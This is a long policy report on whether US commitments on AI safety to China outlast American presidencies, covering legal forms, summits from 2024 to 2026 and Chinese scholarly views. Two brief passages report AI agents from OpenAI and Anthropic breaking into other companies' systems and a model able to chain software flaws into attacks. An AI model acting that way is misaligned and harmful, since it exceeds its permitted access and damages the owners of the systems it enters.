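# Whether US Commitments on AI Outlast Elections, as Judged from Beijing

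## What a US promise on AI is made of, and who can undo it

Nearly all of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States and China. The two governments compete over the technology, but since May 2024 they have also talked, on and off, about its dangers, such as an AI model that helps terrorists build a weapon, or an AI-driven cyberattack that one side mistakes for an act of war. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time.

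Beijing has to judge whether any agreement from such meetings will outlast Trump's presidency, a problem that has little to do with AI itself. The US Constitution bars Trump from winning a third election, so another president will take office on 20 January 2029, twenty-six months after the two leaders' latest meeting, in Shenzhen. China might share a finding about a dangerous model, or hold back a project, because Washington has promised to do the same, and the next president might not keep that promise.

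In this report, a commitment is a government's stated promise to act or not act in a given way, whether or not it is legally binding. Its durability is the chance that the United States still keeps it after the administration that made it has left office. A reversal is the ending or undoing of a commitment or policy, by the same administration or a later one.

### The forms a commitment can take

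Durability depends partly on legal form. The usual ranking runs from a leader's word up to a treaty.

| Form | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken assurance by a leader | The president or any successor | At once, with no paperwork |
| Joint statement | Either government | At once |
| Executive order | The president or any successor | The same day, by signature |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually at the president's direction | Months or years for most rules; days for export controls |
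| Executive agreement | The president, in most cases | After the notice period in its text, often six months or a year |
| Statute | Congress and the president together, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months or years, if ever |
| Senate-approved treaty | In practice, the president alone | After the notice period in its text |

A spoken assurance leaves no text to revoke. If a government ignores a joint statement, the other side can embarrass it by pointing to the text, but it has broken no legal duty. Lawyers call this kind of non-binding undertaking between governments a political commitment.

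An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Joe Biden signed a long one on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), notes Trump's own executive order and presidential memorandum on AI security from June 2026. The next president can revoke both just as quickly.

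Agency rules normally take longer to undo, because the agency must propose the change, invite comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. The rules China cares about most are US export controls, which govern the goods and technologies, here mainly AI chips, that companies may sell to China. Congress has exempted these controls from nearly all of the usual procedure, so the Commerce Department can change them in days. The department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the new limits covered chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

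Orders, rules and statutes have another weakness from Beijing's side, which is that they are directed at Americans. China is not a party to them and has no claim if Washington changes its mind. Only joint statements, executive agreements and treaties are made between the two governments. An executive agreement is an international agreement that the United States enters without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, but it can still be binding under international law. The 1979 US-China agreement on science and technology is an example.

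A treaty, at the top of the table, is the hardest form of commitment to make, since it needs 67 votes if all hundred senators are present, but it is not the hardest to leave. The Constitution has no clause on withdrawal, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. Beijing knows this because it once benefited. When the United States recognised the People's Republic in 1979, Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had the power. By then Congress had passed the Taiwan Relations Act, an ordinary statute that no president can repeal alone and that is still in force. A statute is therefore a better safeguard than a treaty against the next president, though a president can still enforce it weakly or use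 any waivers Congress wrote into it.

In May 2026, Semafor asked three senators about opening talks with China on AI, and their answers did not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, backed the administration. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected theft of intellectual property. These answers are weak evidence of whether Congress would support a deal, because three senators are a tiny sample and a senator who supports talks might not vote for a treaty.

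### What the two governments have agreed so far

- Geneva, May 2024. Officials held the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, covering the technology's risks and its governance. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, treats this as the moment when AI became a standing item between the two governments. Form: a meeting of officials below ministerial rank, with no joint text.
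- Lima, November 2024. Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Form: a political commitment without signatures, which each government wrote up in its own summary.
- Busan, October 2025. By Sun's account, both sides stated that they would go on advancing "mutually beneficial cooperation" in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the meeting as a trade deal and leads with fentanyl ingredients and rare earths. Form: on AI, a general statement of intent.
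- Beijing, May 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Form: an understanding between leaders, which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then described on the television channel CNBC.
- Washington, September 2026. The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue, to hold its next round in November, and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Form: two lists of outcomes, one from each capital.
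- Shenzhen, November 2026. Both leaders spoke of keeping AI safe. Form: spoken remarks, and one sentence in China's official account.

Nobody has signed a treaty or an executive agreement on AI in that time, and Congress has passed no statute to back any of these results. Every entry is talk or a political commitment, the forms a new president can drop most easily.

Opinions on the Beijing summit differed from the start. Fudan University (2026) credited it with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In Washington, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the contest over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

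The September lists are firmer and can be compared. Both include the dialogue and the incident channel, but they use different names for the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would now call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese release, as relayed by the state news agency Xinhua in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference in labels is harmless, but it is a small example of how accounts can diverge when each side writes up a deal separately. On the incident channel, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

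The Shenzhen meeting produced even less on paper. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the only sentence on AI reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had used almost the same words at a Shanghai conference in July, as quoted by Xiao, and again in Washington in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). So it was a stock phrase, and probably not a concession Trump won from Xi at the meeting.

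The American side announced more. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that two months earlier he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead. The shift was toward cooperation, but it happened under one president and without an election, which suggests that spoken positions are not very reliable.

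The meeting's most specific result is also the least documented. Back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention any such agreement, so the evidence for it is what Bessent said on television. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried, he described it in three ways: humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI must not act alone in "major military actions", and no major operation should be "launched" without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last might not. With only spoken remarks to go on, nobody can hold a later president to any of the three, or even establish which one the leaders meant.

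Trump and Xi did agree on a written statement with Vladimir Putin that day, but it did not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text, whose four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. Putin remarked that even this statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

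### Has the dialogue met?

Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wrote on 31 August 2026 that the United States and China had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in May had therefore not begun by the end of the summer. Xiao held Beijing partly responsible, because it had not publicly set out a clear agenda and so left the Americans to propose most of the topics.

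Three weeks later, on 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for economic and trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" but gives no further detail on AI. The Chinese release after the Washington summit then referred to a "next round" in November, which makes sense only if Beijing counted New York as the first. Yet the same release says the leaders agreed to "establish" the dialogue, which they had already agreed to start four months earlier.

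It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Thorbecke wrote on 1 December only that the safety talks "were supposed to take place" alongside the summit. China's account of the day includes Xi's sentence but does not mention a separate session, a delegation or a date for the next round.

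A vice-premier and a Treasury Secretary can settle things that the officials in Geneva could only report home, but they were there to negotiate trade, and they now discuss AI alongside tariffs. The tariff truce may have to wait for Trump and Xi's next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne, so a tariff dispute could easily push AI off the agenda. Bessent will also probably leave office with Trump. Xiao proposes something more modest, a joint technical working group that meets regularly and named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Career officials could staff both, and they mostly keep their jobs when a president leaves.

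As things stand, a president who lost interest in the talks in 2029 could end them by not scheduling the next round, with nothing to revoke and no notice to give. The Geneva dialogue stalled this way. Sun calls AI a standing item from May 2024, but no second official meeting followed for more than two years. Trump's return cannot explain the first eight months of that gap, because Biden, who had sent the delegation, was still president.

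## The view that American promises end with the president who made them

The Geneva dialogue stopped meeting without anyone cancelling it, but new presidents have cancelled other American commitments, in one case within hours of taking the oath. People who think an AI deal with Washington is worth little usually start from those cancellations. They argue that a president can legally undo most of what the last one promised. Their political argument is that candidates win votes by pledging to undo an opponent's work, and that a foreign government cannot save a deal by keeping its own side of it.

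The main evidence for this view comes from American policy on AI safety since 2023 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, to which China was a party.

### From Biden's AI order to Trump's accord

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its central requirement was that companies report their most powerful models to the government. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. A company had to report its plans for training such a model, its protections against theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The requirement covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, or more than $10^{23}$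 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

In two other passages of the same document, Biden offered China cooperation and proposed to monitor Chinese companies. He promised to promote safety principles "with other nations, including our competitors", and he told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks.

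The order lasted less than fifteen months. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Trump did so on inauguration day with Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 Biden-era actions and is reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order is fifty-ninth on the list. In the preamble, Trump objects to diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI.

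Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as his letter to the Speaker of the House that March confirms. Some accounts give the date as 23 January, an understandable mistake because Executive Order 14179, which he signed that day, begins with the statement that it "revokes certain existing AI policies". But the Federal Register's text of that order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), later refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Trump's December 2025 order, published there as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes the same mistake by attributing the revocation to the 23 January order.

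The second order mattered because it replaced the old policy with a new one, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the government's team for testing advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security". The centre's new tasks included assessing the AI systems of "adversaries", partly to find hidden back doors, and resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies.

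American diplomacy moved the same way. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, a researcher who has worked at several Chinese institutes, traces the shift through 2025. In February, the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which 61 countries and blocs endorsed. In September, a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China argued for multilateral oversight. Li points out that the two governments had swapped positions in two years.

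Trump then partly reversed course. In May 2026 he postponed signing an order on checking advanced models because he feared it would weaken America's lead. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar one. Under that order, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), the government may examine the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release if the developer agrees.

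The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The companies also promised to work on keeping their tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

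This turn came under the same president. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The AI record is good evidence that American policy can change quickly. Within three years Washington went from compulsory reporting to a programme of AI dominance and then to a voluntary pact. A foreign government that had based its plans on Biden's order would have had to redo them in January 2025, and again in the second half of 2026.

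The record contains little evidence, though, of broken promises to China. Biden's order instructed Americans, and its line about competitors did not commit him to any particular step. The one AI commitment Biden made to Xi in person, the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, has held up better than the order. In Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, the same principle also covers other military decisions.

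Model testing also survived. Under Lutnick's statement, CAISI continues to work on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons through voluntary agreements with developers. The law firm DWT (2026) traced that process to the Biden administration and expected Trump's June order to build on it. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a statement that called the renaming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission". Trump mostly removed mandatory requirements and changed the wording. A Chinese official who wanted to compare test methods with an American counterpart could have gone to the Institute in 2024 and to its successor, which has some of the same duties, in 2026.

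### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran case affected China directly. In July 2015 Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. China and the United States also led the group that was to redesign Iran's Arak reactor to produce less plutonium.

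The Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment. In a letter to Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, the State Department described it as "not a treaty or an executive agreement". Pompeo was Secretary of State when Trump withdrew from the deal three years later. In March 2015, before the deal was reached, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

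Trump campaigned in 2016 on a promise to renegotiate the Iran nuclear deal. A law Congress had passed to oversee the deal required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. Trump did so in April and July 2017 but refused in October. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected Iran's facilities, continued to report that Iran was keeping to the terms. Some critics disagreed because Iran had not disclosed all its past weapons research. On 8 May 2018, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal.

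During the October dispute, the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* wrote that the United States' standing as a major power would suffer if it broke a deal simply because the government had changed hands. After the withdrawal, China's foreign ministry expressed regret. Gong Xiaosheng, China's special envoy for the Middle East, said that China would keep carrying out the agreement and that "dialogue is better than confrontation".

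After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, its restored sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. In 2019 Washington penalised Zhuhai Zhenrong, a Chinese state oil trader, for buying Iranian oil, even though Beijing had kept its side of the deal.

The failure to revive the Iran nuclear deal after Trump left office makes it harder to blame him alone. Biden took office in 2021 wanting to revive the deal. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, but Biden's negotiators could not give one because he had no power to bind his successors. The talks failed, partly because of this. This is a textbook commitment problem, in which both sides might gain from a deal but one cannot make its promise believable.

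The Iran deal's length did not protect it either. It ran to 159 pages with its annexes and had the backing of a Security Council resolution, but it survived less than sixteen months of the next presidency. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in September 2026 that Trump and Xi could settle the AI question with something like "a one-page document".

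Still, an AI agreement would probably survive a change of president better than the Iran deal did. The Iran deal divided the American parties from the start, and quitting it let Trump restore valuable sanctions. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the September agreement with China on a channel for AI incidents. A future president would recover much less by quitting that agreement. The three senators Semafor questioned about AI talks did not divide by party either. A deeper bargain, in which the United States held back a military project or relaxed its chip controls, would be more like the Iran deal.

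### Hass's reading of Beijing

The fullest recent statement of this view comes from Ryan Hass, an American who handled China policy on Barack Obama's National Security Council and now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution in Washington. In *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, Hass (2026) set out to explain why Trump had received very little in return for praising Xi, playing down Taiwan and easing some technology limits.

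Part of Hass's explanation is that Beijing doubts any improvement would last. In his account, Chinese leaders see Trump as a welcome reprieve, not a permanent change in American strategy. Most of the American national security establishment wants a tougher line than Trump's, and whoever takes office in January 2029 may care less about China's concerns. Hass concludes that Beijing "cannot have confidence that any deals reached with [Trump] will be permanent or lasting".

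Trump could also turn against China during his own term, and Hass points to 2020 as a precedent. In January of that year the two governments signed a "phase one" trade agreement, under which China promised to buy far more American goods. Trump celebrated the deal, but within months he was accusing China of unleashing COVID-19 on the world and spoiling his chance of re-election. Hass writes that Chinese leaders remember this and now press for frequent meetings because they assume a president who is personally involved is less likely to turn on them.

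The episode supports the argument less well than it first appears to. Trump changed his tone and much of his China policy in 2020, but neither he nor Biden withdrew from the trade agreement. China bought much less than it had promised. The agreement stayed in place, but the warm relationship around it broke down. That may be the better lesson for AI, because a dialogue depends on goodwill far more than a purchase schedule does.

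The essay offers only indirect evidence of what Beijing believes about American promises. Hass quotes Chinese scholars who call the United States "the top strategic threat" and a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security that warns of wars during shifts of power. These passages show that influential Chinese expect hostility, but none of them addresses how long American promises last. Hass makes an informed inference on that point, but also lists other reasons for Chinese caution, such as growing confidence and trouble at home, and does not rank them.

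His forecast for the September summit held up fairly well. Two weeks beforehand, he wrote that joint principles for reducing AI risks were probably out of reach but that the leaders might signal a willingness to work on safety. They agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but not on any principles. Any of his explanations would have predicted this result, so it is weak evidence that elections are the one that matters.

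### What Chinese officials and scholars say themselves

Chinese complaints that Washington does not keep its word on trade are easy to find. The bluntest is a white paper that China's State Council, its cabinet, published in June 2019, during the first trade war. A whole chapter argues that the United States "has backtracked on its commitments" and lists three occasions, all within fifteen months and under the same president.

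The Commerce Ministry made a similar charge in June 2025, when it accused Washington of seriously violating the tariff truce the two sides had agreed in Geneva three weeks earlier. Its grievances included new American guidance on AI chips, but this concerned AI as a traded good, not safety pledges. Again, no election had taken place between the agreement and the alleged violation.

In China-US Focus' *Interview with Da Wei* (2025), Da, who directs the Tsinghua centre where Sun and Xiao also work, described an administration in which "Trump dominates" and the others mostly keep quiet. When a cabinet member does speak, he said, outsiders cannot be sure whether they are hearing official policy. He gave the example of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had tried to rally Asian governments against a Chinese threat and later told his Chinese counterpart that the United States sought no conflict.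 Da was talking about American policy in general. He forecast that stability could outlast the 2026 midterms but that real improvement would be "exceptionally challenging".

By that account, a promise from Bessent, who has done most of the talking on AI, is worth only as much as Trump's backing for it. But Da singled out Bessent as someone Trump listens to, so his promises may carry more weight than Hegseth's.

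The official tone on AI is different. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian, asked in July 2026 about possible talks, said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two leaders had agreed. The ministry repeated the message after the Washington summit, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In neither statement did the ministry express doubt about what happens after Trump.

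In June 2026, People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, published a sharper complaint, Cui Yige's *AI for good* (2026). Cui wrote that despite the agreement reached in May, some American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation". This charge of bad faith is specific to AI, but it concerns people who were working against the agreement while the president who made it was still in office.

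Few of these statements concern AI, and none of those that do mentions the next election. The *Global Times* article on Iran comes closest to stating the view outright, but it is nine years old and not about AI. The silence is weak evidence that Beijing rejects the view, because a foreign ministry that wants a dialogue has no reason to announce that it expects the dialogue to end in 2029, and Chinese officials rarely comment on other countries' elections. The doubt may well be common in private, but those who express it openly about AI are mainly Americans such as Hass.

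### One man, one party or the system

People who doubt American promises disagree about what makes these promises unreliable, and what Beijing should do before 2029 depends heavily on which explanation is right.

The white paper's three reversals, the turn of 2020 and Da's description of a one-man administration all suggest that the unreliability lies with Trump. Some Chinese commentators saw an opportunity in his character. Brookings' *What do Chinese analysts expect for China-US relations under Trump 2.0?*, a survey of Chinese opinion after the 2024 election, cites a widely shared WeChat post which argued that Trump "can be manipulated, managed, and leveraged" because he values personal ties over rules. A Shanghai investor had made much the same case after the 2016 election, in an article titled "How Trump Is Good for China", less than two years before the trade war began.

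If American promises are unreliable because of Trump, the problem ends when he leaves office, and China should take only quick, easy gains from him and save serious commitments for his successor. The Iran nuclear deal is evidence against this view, because Biden wanted to restore the American promise but could not make it credible again.

Blaming the Republicans also has some support. Republican senators warned Iran in advance that the US might leave the nuclear deal, and their party supported Trump when he left it. But Trump also left the Paris climate agreement, so the two withdrawals don't show how much of the blame is the party's and how much is his. Democrats cancel what they inherit too. On his first day in office, in January 2021, Biden signed an order revoking several of Trump's orders, and it is now on Trump's list of 78 revocations. Carter, a Democrat, ended the defence treaty with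 Taiwan.

Even so, if the partisan answer is right and Republicans are the ones who abandon foreign agreements, an AI agreement signed by Trump is better protected than one signed by a Democrat. A Republican successor would have to repudiate Trump to withdraw, and a Democratic successor would belong to the party that tends to stay in agreements. Beijing should then hurry to sign before 2029. This reasoning holds only if Democrats like the agreement's content, and Blumenthal's distrust of China as a partner suggests that some would not.

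The last answer is that the system is at fault, and it comes in two versions. In the legal version, any president can revoke what rests on a president's word, so the form of an agreement matters much more than who wins in 2028. In the other version, which the Brookings survey found most widespread among Chinese analysts, the cause is rivalry: America's wish to stay on top, its hostility to communism and China's growing strength. Better drafting can't fix these, and one commentator quoted in the survey thought they made any real easing of tensions "nearly impossible" in the short and medium term.

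Hass's account mostly fits this second version, since he sees Trump as the exception and a tougher Washington as the rule. His claim is narrower than the view that American promises end with the president who made them. If the United States keeps returning to rivalry, the softer parts of Trump's China policy, including the AI dialogue, would be the first to end in 2029, while the restrictions would stay.

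## The view that pressure on China outlasts every president

Hass, an American, predicts that the restrictions on China will stay after Trump leaves. Several Chinese scholars predict much the same, based on what recent presidents kept and dropped when they took office. They see one long effort to hold back China's technology, in which each president changed the methods but not the aim, whereas American accounts of AI policy usually describe a sharp turn from Biden to Trump.

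### What three presidencies kept and dropped

Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, use an eight-row table to set out American AI policy under the first Trump administration, Biden and the second Trump administration. Lu Chuanying is a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue is a doctoral student there. They conclude that Trump's second administration keeps every inherited tool that makes the United States more competitive, and weakens or scraps the rules it sees as obstacles. Six of the table's rows concern what China can expect.

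| | Trump, 2017–21 | Biden, 2021–25 | Trump, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Promise to double it | Continued | Continued, with more stress on market competition |
| Regulation | Agencies told to remove obstacles | A framework of accountability | Deregulation, with some risk rules for agencies |
| Safety and ethics | Balanced against innovation | High priority | Played down, except in high-risk areas |
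| Export controls | General concern to protect technology | Strict limits on chips and models | Tighter limits on China, plus promotion of American systems worldwide |
| Talent | Training Americans | Attracting the best from abroad | Torn between the two, with tighter visas |
| International work | New AI alliances | Multilateral cooperation, shared rules with allies | Mostly unilateral, with a few alliances built around US industry |

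Research funding hardly changes from one president to the next, and export controls only get tighter. Regulation and safety policy change with the president. Biden expanded both, and Trump cut them back, most visibly by revoking Biden's executive order on AI.

The table supports the rule less firmly than Lu and Cai suggest. Biden was the only president of the period to introduce much AI safety regulation, so the claim that such rules get scrapped rests on a single change of government. Trump also kept some of it. As Lu and Cai point out, two 2025 memos from the White House budget office still require federal agencies to manage the risks of the AI they use.

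The talent row contradicts the rule. Lu and Cai cite an estimate that about 70% of AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. A government that kept everything useful for competition would keep admitting them, but Trump has been making it harder for them to come. Immigration politics explains this better than rivalry with China does. The article also credits Trump's government with tightening "Buy American" rules in February 2024, when Biden was president, an easy mistake for anyone who sees the two governments as alike.

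Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University, divides the same years into three stages in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. In his first term, Trump mostly blocked particular companies, such as Huawei. Biden targeted bottlenecks for Chinese AI as a whole, from chip design and software tools to the fast memory that AI chips need. Since 2025, Trump has also pushed other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards. Cai says that Trump's revocation of Biden's AI orders "in no sense represents a relaxation" of the competition, and that Americans agree on competing with China but disagree about how to do it.

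This view usefully corrects the idea that Washington's AI policy simply swings from one president to the next. Biden's chip controls were separate from his AI order, so revoking the order did not affect them. Trump freed American labs from paperwork so that they could move faster, which would not make the US seem any friendlier to Beijing.

Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), argue that Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden all treated AI as a technology that served the country, though they differed over how much to regulate it. In his second term, they argue, Trump breaks with this approach and treats AI as a form of power, both America's and his own. Pressure on China still continues under the new approach. Their examples include a February 2025 memorandum directing officials to restrict Chinese investment in American AI, and additions to the Entity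 List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

Their account of restraint differs from Lu and Cai's. They read Trump as lifting controls on companies whose technology adds to his power and imposing them on companies whose technology threatens it. They cite Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic developed in April 2026 that could find software flaws and chain them into a complete attack. By early May, they note, the administration was considering a government review of new models. Trump's June order on voluntary checks supports their reading. So a safety rule can return when a president decides he needs it, which Lu and Cai's rule about obstacles does not predict.

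### How rivalry became the starting point

Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao of Nanjing University examine American policy towards China as a whole, not just on AI. In *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* ("From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0", 2025), they divide the years since 2017 into four phases. In the first, Washington relabelled China a "strategic competitor". In the second, from April 2018, it acted on that label with tariffs and an export ban on the telecoms company ZTE. In the third, from that October, it widened the pressure to Taiwan and to allies' 5G networks. The fourth began with Biden, who kept Trump's course and, in their judgement, went further.

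Zhu and Ling call the result an "anchoring effect," meaning that US policy now starts from an assumption of rivalry with China, whichever party governs. Part of their explanation is bureaucratic. The State Department, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security all set up units devoted to China, and the House of Representatives created a select committee on China. A 2022 law put $52.7 billion into the American chip industry and barred recipients from investing in China. The rest of their explanation is political, since members of both parties gain by looking tough on China. After the 2022 midterms, each party controlled one chamber of Congress, and China policy did not change.

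Zhang (2026), in the Washington-based Institute for China-America Studies' *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, describes something similar in Congress. Members introduced far fewer bills in late 2025, partly because of a long government shutdown, but a larger share of them mentioned China. A bill that mentions China is not necessarily hostile or likely to pass, so this is better evidence of attention than of pressure.

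Yet Zhu and Ling do not think the pressure can last. They argue that the United States will find it hard to keep up its present China policy over the long term, for several reasons:

- The parties agree on rivalry but not on its limits. Democrats want to manage the competition and work with China on climate and health, while Republicans see less point in cooperating.
- Business resists. Within weeks of the first big chip controls, in October 2022, Nvidia had designed a chip for China that needed no licence.
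- Allies depend on trade with China and have not formed a united front against it.
- The results are poor. China's exports grew by 7.1% in 2024, and its companies found substitutes for some American technology.

The last point has since gained support. Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn that the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows that chip restrictions have not kept Chinese developers from the frontier, though its makers admit it trails the best American systems.

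But poor results do not necessarily end a policy. The American embargo on Cuba has lasted more than sixty years without achieving its aims, and Washington usually treats leaks in chip controls as a reason to tighten them. Zhu and Ling expect no change in the short term and do not say when the long term begins. If they are right, Beijing has a reason to wait, because it may have to concede less for relief later than it would today. The risk is that they are wrong and waiting leaves China short of computing power for years.

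### Fragile relief and lasting restrictions

None of these scholars applies the pattern directly to agreements, but it is easy to extend. If Washington eased chip licences and offered a dialogue on AI in return for a Chinese concession, a later president could refuse the licences and let the dialogue lapse. The Entity List, the controls on chipmaking equipment and the offices that run them would remain, so China would lose the benefits of the deal while still facing US pressure.

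China Daily's *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* (2025), an editorial in a state-run newspaper, comes closest to this complaint. It contrasts the Geneva talks of May 2024 with the sweeping limits on AI chip exports that Biden announced a week before he left office, and accuses his administration of having "gone through the motions" of cooperating. That charge concerns a single president who held talks while restricting exports. Later events only partly fit the asymmetry. The Geneva dialogue lapsed, as the view predicts, but Trump's Commerce Department declined to enforce the chip limits.

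The United States often eases restrictions on China in ways that are easy to reverse. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule for a year that November, after Trump and Xi met in Busan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the pause, but only until 10 January 2027. If officials do nothing, the rule takes effect again, so a future administration would not have to decide to restore it.

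However, China also grants its concessions for short, renewable periods. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that Beijing extended its suspension of tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies on the same day, also for two months. Such short terms may simply be how two governments that distrust each other keep a truce.

### The relaxations of 2025 and 2026

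Pressure on China has not always grown, since Trump loosened chip controls several times. In July 2025 he let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, which his administration had blocked in April. In December he approved sales of the far stronger H200. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced early in 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's last chip rule, but did not replace it until November 2026. In between, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

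Lu and Cai, writing before the H200 decision, explain the H20's return as a tactical loosening. On their account, the American government would take about 15% of the revenue and could demand checks on where the chips went, while Nvidia would win back customers from Huawei. The explanation has some support, since Nvidia itself argued that selling to China served American strategy. But if banning the chips and lifting the ban both count as pressure, nothing Washington does could count against the theory.

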